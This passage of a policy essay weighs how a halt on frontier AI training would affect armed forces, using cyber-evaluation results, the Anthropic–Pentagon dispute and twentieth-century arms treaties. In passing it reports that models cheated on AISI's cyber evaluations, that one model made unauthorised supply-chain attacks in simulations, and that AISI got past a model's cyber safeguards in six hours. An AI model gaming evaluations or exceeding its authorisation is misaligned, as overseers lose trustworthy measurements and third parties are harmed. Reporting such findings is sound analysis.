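In February 2026 no model had finished the attack, but by July the best ones finished it in most attempts. Each model had only ten attempts, so luck could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a network representing an industrial site that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump. Once a halt took effect, the draft by Scher and colleagues would treat the extra work on such a version as post-training and cap it.

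The test is easier than a real attack. AISI gives the model initial access to a network built with a route through it. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. According to its list of posts, AISI also reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. As of late October, the list included no newer result on The Last Ones. But scores on the test were still rising when models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the results understate what an army with plenty of chips could do.

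The simulation's lack of defenders matters most when comparing a weak model with a strong one. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, slightly better than a single attempt by a model that succeeds six times in ten. In the simulation, an army could therefore make up for an older model by running it more often. Against a defended network, the first failed attempts might alert the defenders and ruin the rest.

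Tests of exploiting software flaws show larger gaps. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In a joint assessment by CAISI (2026) and AISI, the most capable models ran code of the attacker's choice, the worst outcome for the victim, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

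A further jump came in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular tested it, in cooperation with OpenAI, on 226 challenges that use real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was about as good as Sol at evasion, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%. A spy agency that wants to stay inside a network for months might care more about evasion than about the number of flaws found.

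Newer models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reused a set of hacking puzzles that RAND had earlier given to human volunteers. Chatbots from August 2025 had given the volunteers no statistically significant help, even with eight hours to work. In April 2026 the researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models operate a computer, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Part of that gain came from letting the model act on a computer instead of advising a person, and an army could give an old model the same ability during a halt. The researchers caution that tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

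AISI's measurements allow a rough estimate of how far a state would fall behind if its models stopped improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, after a year without improvement, a state's models could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as a rival's improving models could. AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling would make the fraction about a third. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend, and AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently. The estimates are weakest for long operations because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

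That disadvantage falls on a state that stops alone or whose rival cheats. If both sides stop, neither gains AI that can do the longer tasks. Both would also avoid some safety problems, since AISI reported in September that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A mutual freeze might make existing cyber models less useful for attack over time. Defenders could run the same models on their own software and fix the flaws they found, while attackers' models would get only modestly better at finding new ones. The size of this effect would depend on how quickly armies patch old equipment and how many flaws their programmers, with or without AI, put into new software.

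### Planning and command

Nobody has published comparable measurements for planning or command. Public evidence on whether newer models give commanders better advice than older ones consists mainly of officials' statements. Payne's crisis games measured how readily models escalate, not whether their plans would work.

Cyber results are a poor guide to how much newer models would improve military planning. A program can score millions of attempted attacks, but a campaign plan is tested in practice only once, months later, and war games are an imperfect substitute. Newer models could therefore be far better at hacking but only slightly better at planning.

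Armies could test how much newer models improve planning without waiting for a war. A staff college could give several teams the same exercise, some with last year's model, some with the newest and some with none, and have experienced officers judge the plans without knowing which team wrote them. If armed forces have run such trials, they have not published the results. Until they do, the claim that the next model will transform command is a guess, as is the claim that today's models are good enough.

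### Who would gain from a freeze

A halt would preserve whatever gap existed on its first day, so its date would matter to both governments. If a halt had begun at the end of June 2026, China's best public model would have averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, and never finished the attack. If it had begun a month later, China's best would have averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps by then. Each government would want talks to end just after its own laboratories released a new model and just before its rival's did.

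The gap between open and closed models is modest when measured in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed American models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average lag for China is similar, at about seven months, but covers AI capabilities in general. AISI warns that its results do not extend beyond cyber and do not show whether open models will match the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

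A six-month lag would hurt the follower more under a halt than in a race, because the follower might never reach the leader's current capability. A halt would hurt China most if it came just after a jump in American capability.

The gap between two armies could still be smaller than the gap between their countries' best models. The Decoder reports that AISI needed only six hours of work to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI has since updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. A foreign intelligence service might therefore get some use out of publicly available American models.

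A halt would also make stealing a model more worthwhile. A frontier model copied during a race will be out of date within a year, but one copied during a halt would stay near the top for as long as the halt lasted, and the thief could run it on chips it already had. Governments would need to guard the old models better than companies guard new ones now.

A halt would leave countries without leading laboratories better off in some respects, because it would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. These countries can already download Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was a weaker attacker and got less far than the others.

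These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or given to testers. A defence ministry deciding when to accept a halt would also have to guess what its rival's laboratories have kept back.

### Keeping a model without controlling it

Permission to keep using existing models is worth less to a state that doesn't hold the weights or set the terms of use. The United States learned this in 2026 with Anthropic, then the main supplier of AI for its classified work.

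In negotiations with the Pentagon, Amodei would not let the department use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Michael wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses, but Amodei refused because American law allows some domestic surveillance. According to The Intercept (2026), Anthropic said the talks collapsed because it could not get the two prohibitions into the contract. Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months.

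Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration by enemies. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the government had never publicly done this to an American company. Government lawyers argued in court that the company's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations.

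In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the sort of danger the statute covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

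Nobody has shown that Anthropic ever planned to interfere with a military system, and Lin found no basis for believing it would. But the majority's worry applies even without bad intent, because a supplier that trains and updates a model can change what it will do. An army may not notice the change until it needs the model.

OpenAI, the Pentagon's replacement supplier, also limits how its models can be used. Soon after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic failed, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work and listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these closely resemble the limits that led to Anthropic losing its contract, and The Intercept asked how OpenAI could avoid the same conflict. AI Spectrum India reports that the Pentagon would access the models only through the cloud and so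 could not install them on equipment such as weapons.

In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirmed that the new principles cover its existing work for the Pentagon. The principles, which OpenAI published the same day, rule out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation and limits set by people. People must decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long, but they do not have to approve each attack. OpenAI may support targeting work after closer review, and it does not rule out intelligence or offensive operations.

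This leaves an army more room than the contract's ban on directing autonomous weapons seems to, although OpenAI considers the two consistent. The company reserves the right to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" if a partner's conduct repeatedly conflicts with the principles, and it expects to revise them as AI changes. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants Congress to legislate on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind every supplier, and commanders could at least plan for it.

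How much an army could rely on its existing models during a halt would depend on how it got them.

| How the army gets the model | Who can change or withdraw it | Limits on use | Position under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the supplier's cloud service | The supplier | Contract and the supplier's safeguards | Could lose the model and find few replacements |
| As a licensed copy on its own servers | The army | Contract, which a court may have to enforce | Keeps the model, perhaps without the supplier's help |
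| By downloading an open model | Nobody else | Licence, which is hard to enforce | Keeps the model, but probably starts some months behind |
| By training its own | The army | The state's own rules | Keeps the model, if it finished training in time |

AISI counts lasting availability among the benefits of open models, since a provider cannot alter or withdraw a copy that someone else runs. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the strongest open models that AISI and CAISI tested in the summer of 2026, are both Chinese, and the Pentagon would worry that a rival had planted flaws in them. China's armed forces could use the same models without that worry, and no American supplier could withdraw them.

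American allies depend on foreign suppliers even more. In the month before it published its principles, OpenAI arranged to give Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries access to its models for cyber defence. Those governments could keep using the models during a halt only as long as OpenAI, and presumably the US government, allowed it.

Suppliers would have a stronger bargaining position under a halt because fewer replacements for their models would be available, and governments would probably respond by demanding copies. A government could require each of its companies to deposit the weights of its strongest models on the day the halt begins, along with the right to run them for any lawful purpose. Those terms would make the permission for military use much more attractive to a defence ministry. But the companies would lose their main means of enforcing the limits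 on autonomous weapons and surveillance that OpenAI and Anthropic insisted on, and Congress has not yet enacted any of the proposed replacements for those limits.

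## What earlier arms treaties show about rivalry and military consent

A government that gave its defence ministry permanent copies of commercial models would be trading them for the ministry's support, and governments have made similar trades before. Several twentieth-century treaties banned one kind of weapon or test and left related ones legal. Rival states then competed in the legal ones, and senior officers often supported a ban only after their government had promised to fund that competition.

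### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in building battleships. They capped their battleships and battlecruisers at a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. They also agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

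Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that protected trade routes and raided enemy shipping. The five countries agreed that no cruiser would weigh more than 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each could build as many as it liked.

Navies built cruisers up to the size limit. In 1922 Britain's most heavily armed new cruisers had 7.5-inch guns, and neither the American nor the Japanese navy had a modern cruiser with 8-inch guns. By 1930 Japan alone had built or started 12. Diplomats failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, but in London in 1930 they capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, a total of 45.

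After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three largest navies started no new battleships until 1937, except for two that Britain had permission to build. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls the treaty a relative success but notes that several signatories broke its rules or its spirit. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

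The cruiser race suggests that armies might respond to a limit on the size of each training run by training many systems just under 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval.

### Warheads after SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two SALT I agreements. In one, the Interim Agreement, they froze their launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the Soviet Union could have 1,618 land-based missiles, 91 more than it then had, and 950 on submarines. The United States had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines.

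According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, SALT I limited neither the modernisation of existing weapons nor multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), a recent technology that let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Article IV of the agreement, which the National Academies reprint, expressly lets both sides modernise and replace their missiles.

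The table shows what MIRVs added. The later American figures assume three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, and one target for each remaining missile.

| Force | Launchers in the early 1970s | Separate targets with one warhead per missile | Separate targets after MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,150 by the late 1970s |
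| American submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 by the late 1970s |
| Soviet land-based missiles | 1,527 | 1,527 | About 6,400 by the mid-1980s, on 1,398 launchers |

MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each strike a separate target, let the United States hit more than four times as many targets without adding a launcher. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes MIRVs as central to the Soviet build-up too, and says that SALT II, the follow-on agreement of 1979, limited them only moderately. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev became willing to bargain over them about fifteen years after SALT I. By then the superpowers' arsenals had passed 10,000 warheads, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy.

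The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, so SALT I did not start this competition, but negotiators had a chance to stop it. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race* describes a struggle over MIRVs between the Nixon White House and the government's own arms control agency, and calls the outcome "the MIRV mistake". In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban that suited its own position. The Americans, who were already deploying MIRVs, wanted to ban further testing and place inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviets, who had not yet tested any, wanted to ban production but allow tests. AI negotiators would face a similar problem, because a ban on new training favors whichever country has the best existing models.

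The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, and the defence secretary would accept the SALT I agreements only if the United States also pursued a vigorous research programme and modernised the forces it was allowed to keep, according to an analysis republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). They also wanted money for a new missile submarine, the future Trident, and for the B-1 bomber, a type of weapon that SALT I did not limit.

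American negotiators also set a deadline. On 9 May 1972 they warned that the United States would have to withdraw from the treaty if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. The agreement took seven years, and the United States did not withdraw over the delay. A threat to leave can help a government win its generals' support without committing a later government to act on it.

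### Research after the ABM Treaty

The other half of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. Each side could have up to 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Both sides also promised not to build a nationwide defence or a base for one, as the Department of State explained when presenting the treaty.

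The United States made little use of what the treaty allowed. It opened one missile defence site in 1975 and closed it within months, while the Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow. In WGBH's interview *SALT I Negotiations*, a speaker explaining the Joint Chiefs' concerns recalled asking whether the United States would build what the treaty permitted, including a site for continued research and development.

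Competition in missile defence moved into research. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not restrict laboratory research, because neither government could see inside the other's laboratories. But Article V forbade both sides to "develop, test or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told senators that year that the ban on development applied once a prototype reached field testing.

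In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences in space. Its yearly budget grew from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3.5 billion in 1988. In October 1985 his administration argued that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let it develop and test space-based defences that used technologies unknown in 1972, such as lasers, and barred only their deployment. Officials relied on a statement attached to the treaty about systems "based on other physical principles". Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded that the Senate had approved a stricter reading, which also banned developing and testing such defences. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the stricter reading, and the Clinton administration returned to it in 1993.

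The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the wording of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. They began to dispute its meaning thirteen years later, when the United States wanted a technology that the text did not clearly cover. The term "narrow system" would be at least as easy to reinterpret. The treaty's ban also began to apply at field testing, which was visible, whereas an army can test an AI system inside the building where the system was trained.

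### How underground nuclear tests stayed legal

Negotiations over nuclear tests followed a similar course, and official records describe in detail what the generals wanted. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) is a history of the talks based on declassified American documents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 by trying to ban all tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

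Underground nuclear tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1959 American officials announced that the Geneva scientists had understated the problem. The Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. AI inspectors could make similar mistakes if they relied on classified analysis of power readings to decide whether a data centre was suspicious.

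By the end of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had narrowed but not settled their disagreement over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. American officials thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and John F. Kennedy would consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suggested he might accept two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position".

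In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections.

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, count 98 American nuclear tests in 1962, the most in any year, and another 29 by June 1963. They attribute this rush to the expected test ban. An announced halt on AI training would give laboratories the same reason to hurry.

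Testing then continued underground. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which leaves joint American and British tests out of the American column.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |
| 1978 | 19 | 31 |
| 1984 | 18 | 27 |

Norris and Cochran count 836 American underground tests, 720 of them after the United States signed the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear weapons by making underground tests routine. They also call it a public health success, because the superpowers stopped spreading fallout. France and China did not sign. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests and China 23, most of them after the treaty.

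### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the 1963 test ban treaty three weeks before it was signed. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they told the defence secretary that a ban on all but underground tests would be "militarily disadvantageous". They thought it would stop the United States from studying very large explosions, measuring how nuclear blasts affected its missile silos, and developing missile defences. They suspected that the Soviet Union already had much of this knowledge, and expected that it could test secretly, for example with small explosions high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere. They thought only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify the treaty.

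The Chiefs objected to writing detection thresholds into the treaty and allowing tests below a certain size. They warned that thresholds would lead to "endless argument with limited possibilities of objective determination" and preferred a complete ban in each environment. The thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft could cause the same arguments, particularly at secret sites.

Kennedy needed the Chiefs' support because their opposition at the Senate hearings would have doomed the treaty. In August they backed the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards. The government would run "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to attract and retain good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect Soviet tests and follow Soviet nuclear work.

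The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed congressional hearing that October, shows what these promises meant in practice. The underground programme was to pursue as many as feasible of the goals that scientists would otherwise have pursued in the atmosphere, and to reach "the highest practicable rate of progress". To resume atmospheric tests, the Chiefs wanted the country to need only:

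- about two months to test weapons already in the stockpile
- about three months to test new designs
- about six months to measure the effects of explosions

The laboratories would also keep designing devices that might one day need an atmospheric test. They would develop each design until building the device would take about as long as preparing the test site. An army could prepare in the same way for the end of an AI halt.

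Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the hearing that the commission expected to spend about $121 million on readiness over 20 months and $20 million to $25 million a year after that. It had already raised its weapons operating budget for the year by $94.6 million, or about 14%. Representative Craig Hosmer thought this was far too little. He estimated that the safeguards would need about $1 billion in equipment and buildings and $250 million a year to run.

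On 10 September Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report on the history of the safeguards, these assurances won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate. It approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The legal underground tests of the 1960s proved valuable to the armed forces. In 1971 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said the underground programme had made the difference between having the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles and having systems that were at best "a fraction as effective". Poseidon and Minuteman III carried the American MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit.

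The promise to stay ready for atmospheric testing weakened over time. In January 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced it to keeping a "basic capability" to resume the tests, because underground tests had replaced much of their value and staying ready to resume quickly was expensive. A Department of Defense history of the test ban records that the Chiefs, reporting on the period up to September 1976, judged support for readiness adequate but support for underground testing and the laboratories only marginally adequate. In 1993 Congress banned spending on atmospheric readiness. Generals who remember this may want future promises written into law.

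### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They began observing it in March 1976. A second treaty, signed that year, applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, so that neither country could test a weapon under a civilian label. A military exemption for narrow AI would need a similar safeguard against frontier training being labeled as narrow.

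The 150-kiloton limit was hard to check, because seismologists had to estimate an explosion's size from the shaking it caused. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced stronger signals than an American one of the same size. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. Negotiators then strengthened the rules on checking, and the Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990. Inspectors estimating the FLOP in a training run might likewise need to calibrate their instruments on runs of known size in the other country's data centres.

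The 150-kiloton limit applied only to tests, so the United States could still put two new warheads of about 300 and more than 400 kilotons into service in the 1980s. Engineers tested the designs at reduced yield and calculated how they would perform at full yield. Better training methods would weaken a limit on training computation in a similar way.

### The comprehensive ban and the Senate

In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States has observed one ever since. In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The program pays the weapons laboratories to check and maintain the warheads without exploding them, using supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments.

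The stewardship programme was central to the next bargain. In 1995 President Bill Clinton announced that he would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, subject to six safeguards, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* describes the safeguards as measures the United States could take by itself to offset the treaty's perceived risks. They included stewardship, modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and better monitoring and intelligence. Clinton also promised to consult Congress on withdrawing if his advisers could no longer vouch for a type of warhead the country considered critical.

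This persuaded the Chiefs. General Henry Shelton, their chairman, testified in 1999 that they "support ratification of the CTBT with the safeguards package". The Senate accepted an amendment that would have bound future presidents to the safeguards. Joseph Biden, then a senator, argued that it would lock them in "for all time". But the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Opponents argued that nobody could trust the warheads without testing and that other countries could hide small tests.

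If the United States agreed to an AI halt by treaty, its government would have to negotiate separately with the armed forces and the Senate. The Congressional Research Service suggests that safeguards can help win Senate approval because senators can bargain over them, whereas arguments for and against a treaty seldom change votes. Safeguards helped the Limited Test Ban Treaty pass in 1963 but did not save the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, when senators disputed whether the programme meant to replace nuclear testing would work. A defence ministry offered existing models and narrow systems would also ask whether the substitute would work, and nobody could answer from experience.

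The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, although it never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The two countries with the largest arsenals have refrained from testing for decades without a binding comprehensive ban, but only after carrying out hundreds of tests. A country that was behind in AI would have less reason to halt training.

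### What armed forces might ask for in a halt

The Chiefs' requests in 1963 translate fairly directly into what a defence ministry might demand before accepting a halt on frontier training.

| Request in 1963 | Likely equivalent for AI | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Vigorous underground tests | Money for narrow systems and for permitted post-training | Compatible, but may produce methods that also improve general-purpose models |
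| Modern weapons laboratories | Defence laboratories that keep their AI researchers | Conflicts with limits on research |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests | Chips, data and code ready for a frontier training run | Shortens breakout time |
| Better detection of Soviet tests | More intelligence on rivals' data centres | Strengthens it |
| Simple withdrawal, a criterion in the July memorandum | A short notice period | Makes it easier for both sides to leave |

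Monitoring is the easiest request to grant, because a rival's generals and the halt's supporters both want violations detected. Support for laboratories is harder to grant. In 1963 the government promised the highest practicable rate of progress in everything that was still legal. A defence ministry that won the same promise for AI would be paying researchers to look for the methods that Scher and colleagues want to restrict. Negotiators could offer a narrower promise, modelled on stewardship, under which laboratories would test, repair and secure existing models. That would keep skilled people employed and could reduce the danger of agents that exceed their authority.

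The request to stay ready to resume the banned activity is the most dangerous. A country that prepared for atmospheric tests needed at least two months to carry one out, and the first explosion would have revealed what it was doing. One of the Pentagon's planned national centres could finish a very large training run within weeks, and the model could be in use before anyone outside knew.

Governments could instead agree on a minimum delay before resuming large training runs, which the test ban treaties did not include. If connections between chips were so slow that each side needed months of rewiring before a large run, each army could keep its hardware and its right to resume, and each would know how long the other needed.

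### When and how states could leave

Finke studies how an agreement to limit training computation should end. He surveys earlier arms and environmental treaties and finds that none lists conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early. The table shows how much notice some of these agreements require.

| Agreement | Notice | Outcome |
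|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 (limits on long-range nuclear weapons) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |
| Draft halt by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Not in force |
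| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Not in force |

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training, and member states would have to approve them. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

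None of these conditions is about the military balance, although Finke lists military AI and the failure of nuclear deterrence among the risks that states may want to reduce. Generals would probably want to add a condition, such as proof that a rival had no hidden clusters. They might also object to the organisation. Finke leaves the final decision to governments partly because he expects some to worry more about AI than others.

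A fixed term would appeal to armed forces because they would give up frontier training for only five years. But Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend those years preparing for its end, and armies could do the same. In the final year, each government would have to decide whether to keep restraining its laboratories while its rival might be preparing to start training.

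Finke also allows a state to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. In his example, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members who left at once would still have time to stay ahead. In a study he cites of 86 agreements, only 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

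Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier training had joined. He points to disputes such clauses have caused. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, but the United States and others still dispute that its withdrawal was valid.

Armed forces would probably refuse an agreement that they could not leave. In July 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that a nuclear test ban have a quick, uncomplicated withdrawal procedure. Under an AI halt, a ministry that kept its chips running during the notice period could finish several large training runs before it was formally free to start one. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable its large clusters, which protects everyone else but makes leaving a form of disarmament. A compromise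 might let the state keep its chips, provided that foreign inspectors and slow connections between the chips stayed in place until the notice period ended.

A government has the strongest reason to leave an arms treaty when it is at war. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a departing state bound until the end of any armed conflict it is in. The treaty has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

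### Where the comparison fails

The treaties mostly limited things that outsiders could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and a battleship took years to build in a dockyard. SALT I left out MIRVs partly because satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. Wind carried debris from atmospheric nuclear tests across borders, but underground tests were easier to hide. In 1993 the American government disclosed 204 unannounced tests, of which outsiders had detected only 111, according to Norris and Cochran. Like an underground test, a training run is easier to hide than a battleship, although it needs large numbers of chips in one place.

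Weapons also improved slowly, because most improvements required new hardware. The United States had to build a new missile to put MIRVs on its land-based force, and took about five years to deploy 550 of them. An army could send an improved AI model to every base within a day. Competition could therefore shift to the permitted kinds of AI faster than negotiators could respond, while the cruiser race was slow enough for diplomats to catch up with it after eight years.

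Under earlier arms treaties, permitted weapons seldom turned into forbidden ones. Building cruisers, for example, did not give a navy more battleships than the treaty allowed. In AI, researchers using existing models could find a way to train much stronger ones with little computation, so the permitted work could produce what the halt forbids. The nearest precedent is two warheads that the United States designed using tests below 150 kilotons, but those were larger versions of a weapon that both sides already had.

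The motives differ too. Pressure for the 1963 treaty came largely from people who feared fallout. Burr and Montford cite a study for American health authorities that tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Voters could understand that harm, and it gave Kennedy the nonmilitary reason the Chiefs said he would need. Nobody has yet shown that autonomous AI agents have killed people on a similar scale. A president who wanted a halt in 2027 would have to ask generals to give up future models because of a danger most of them have never seen.
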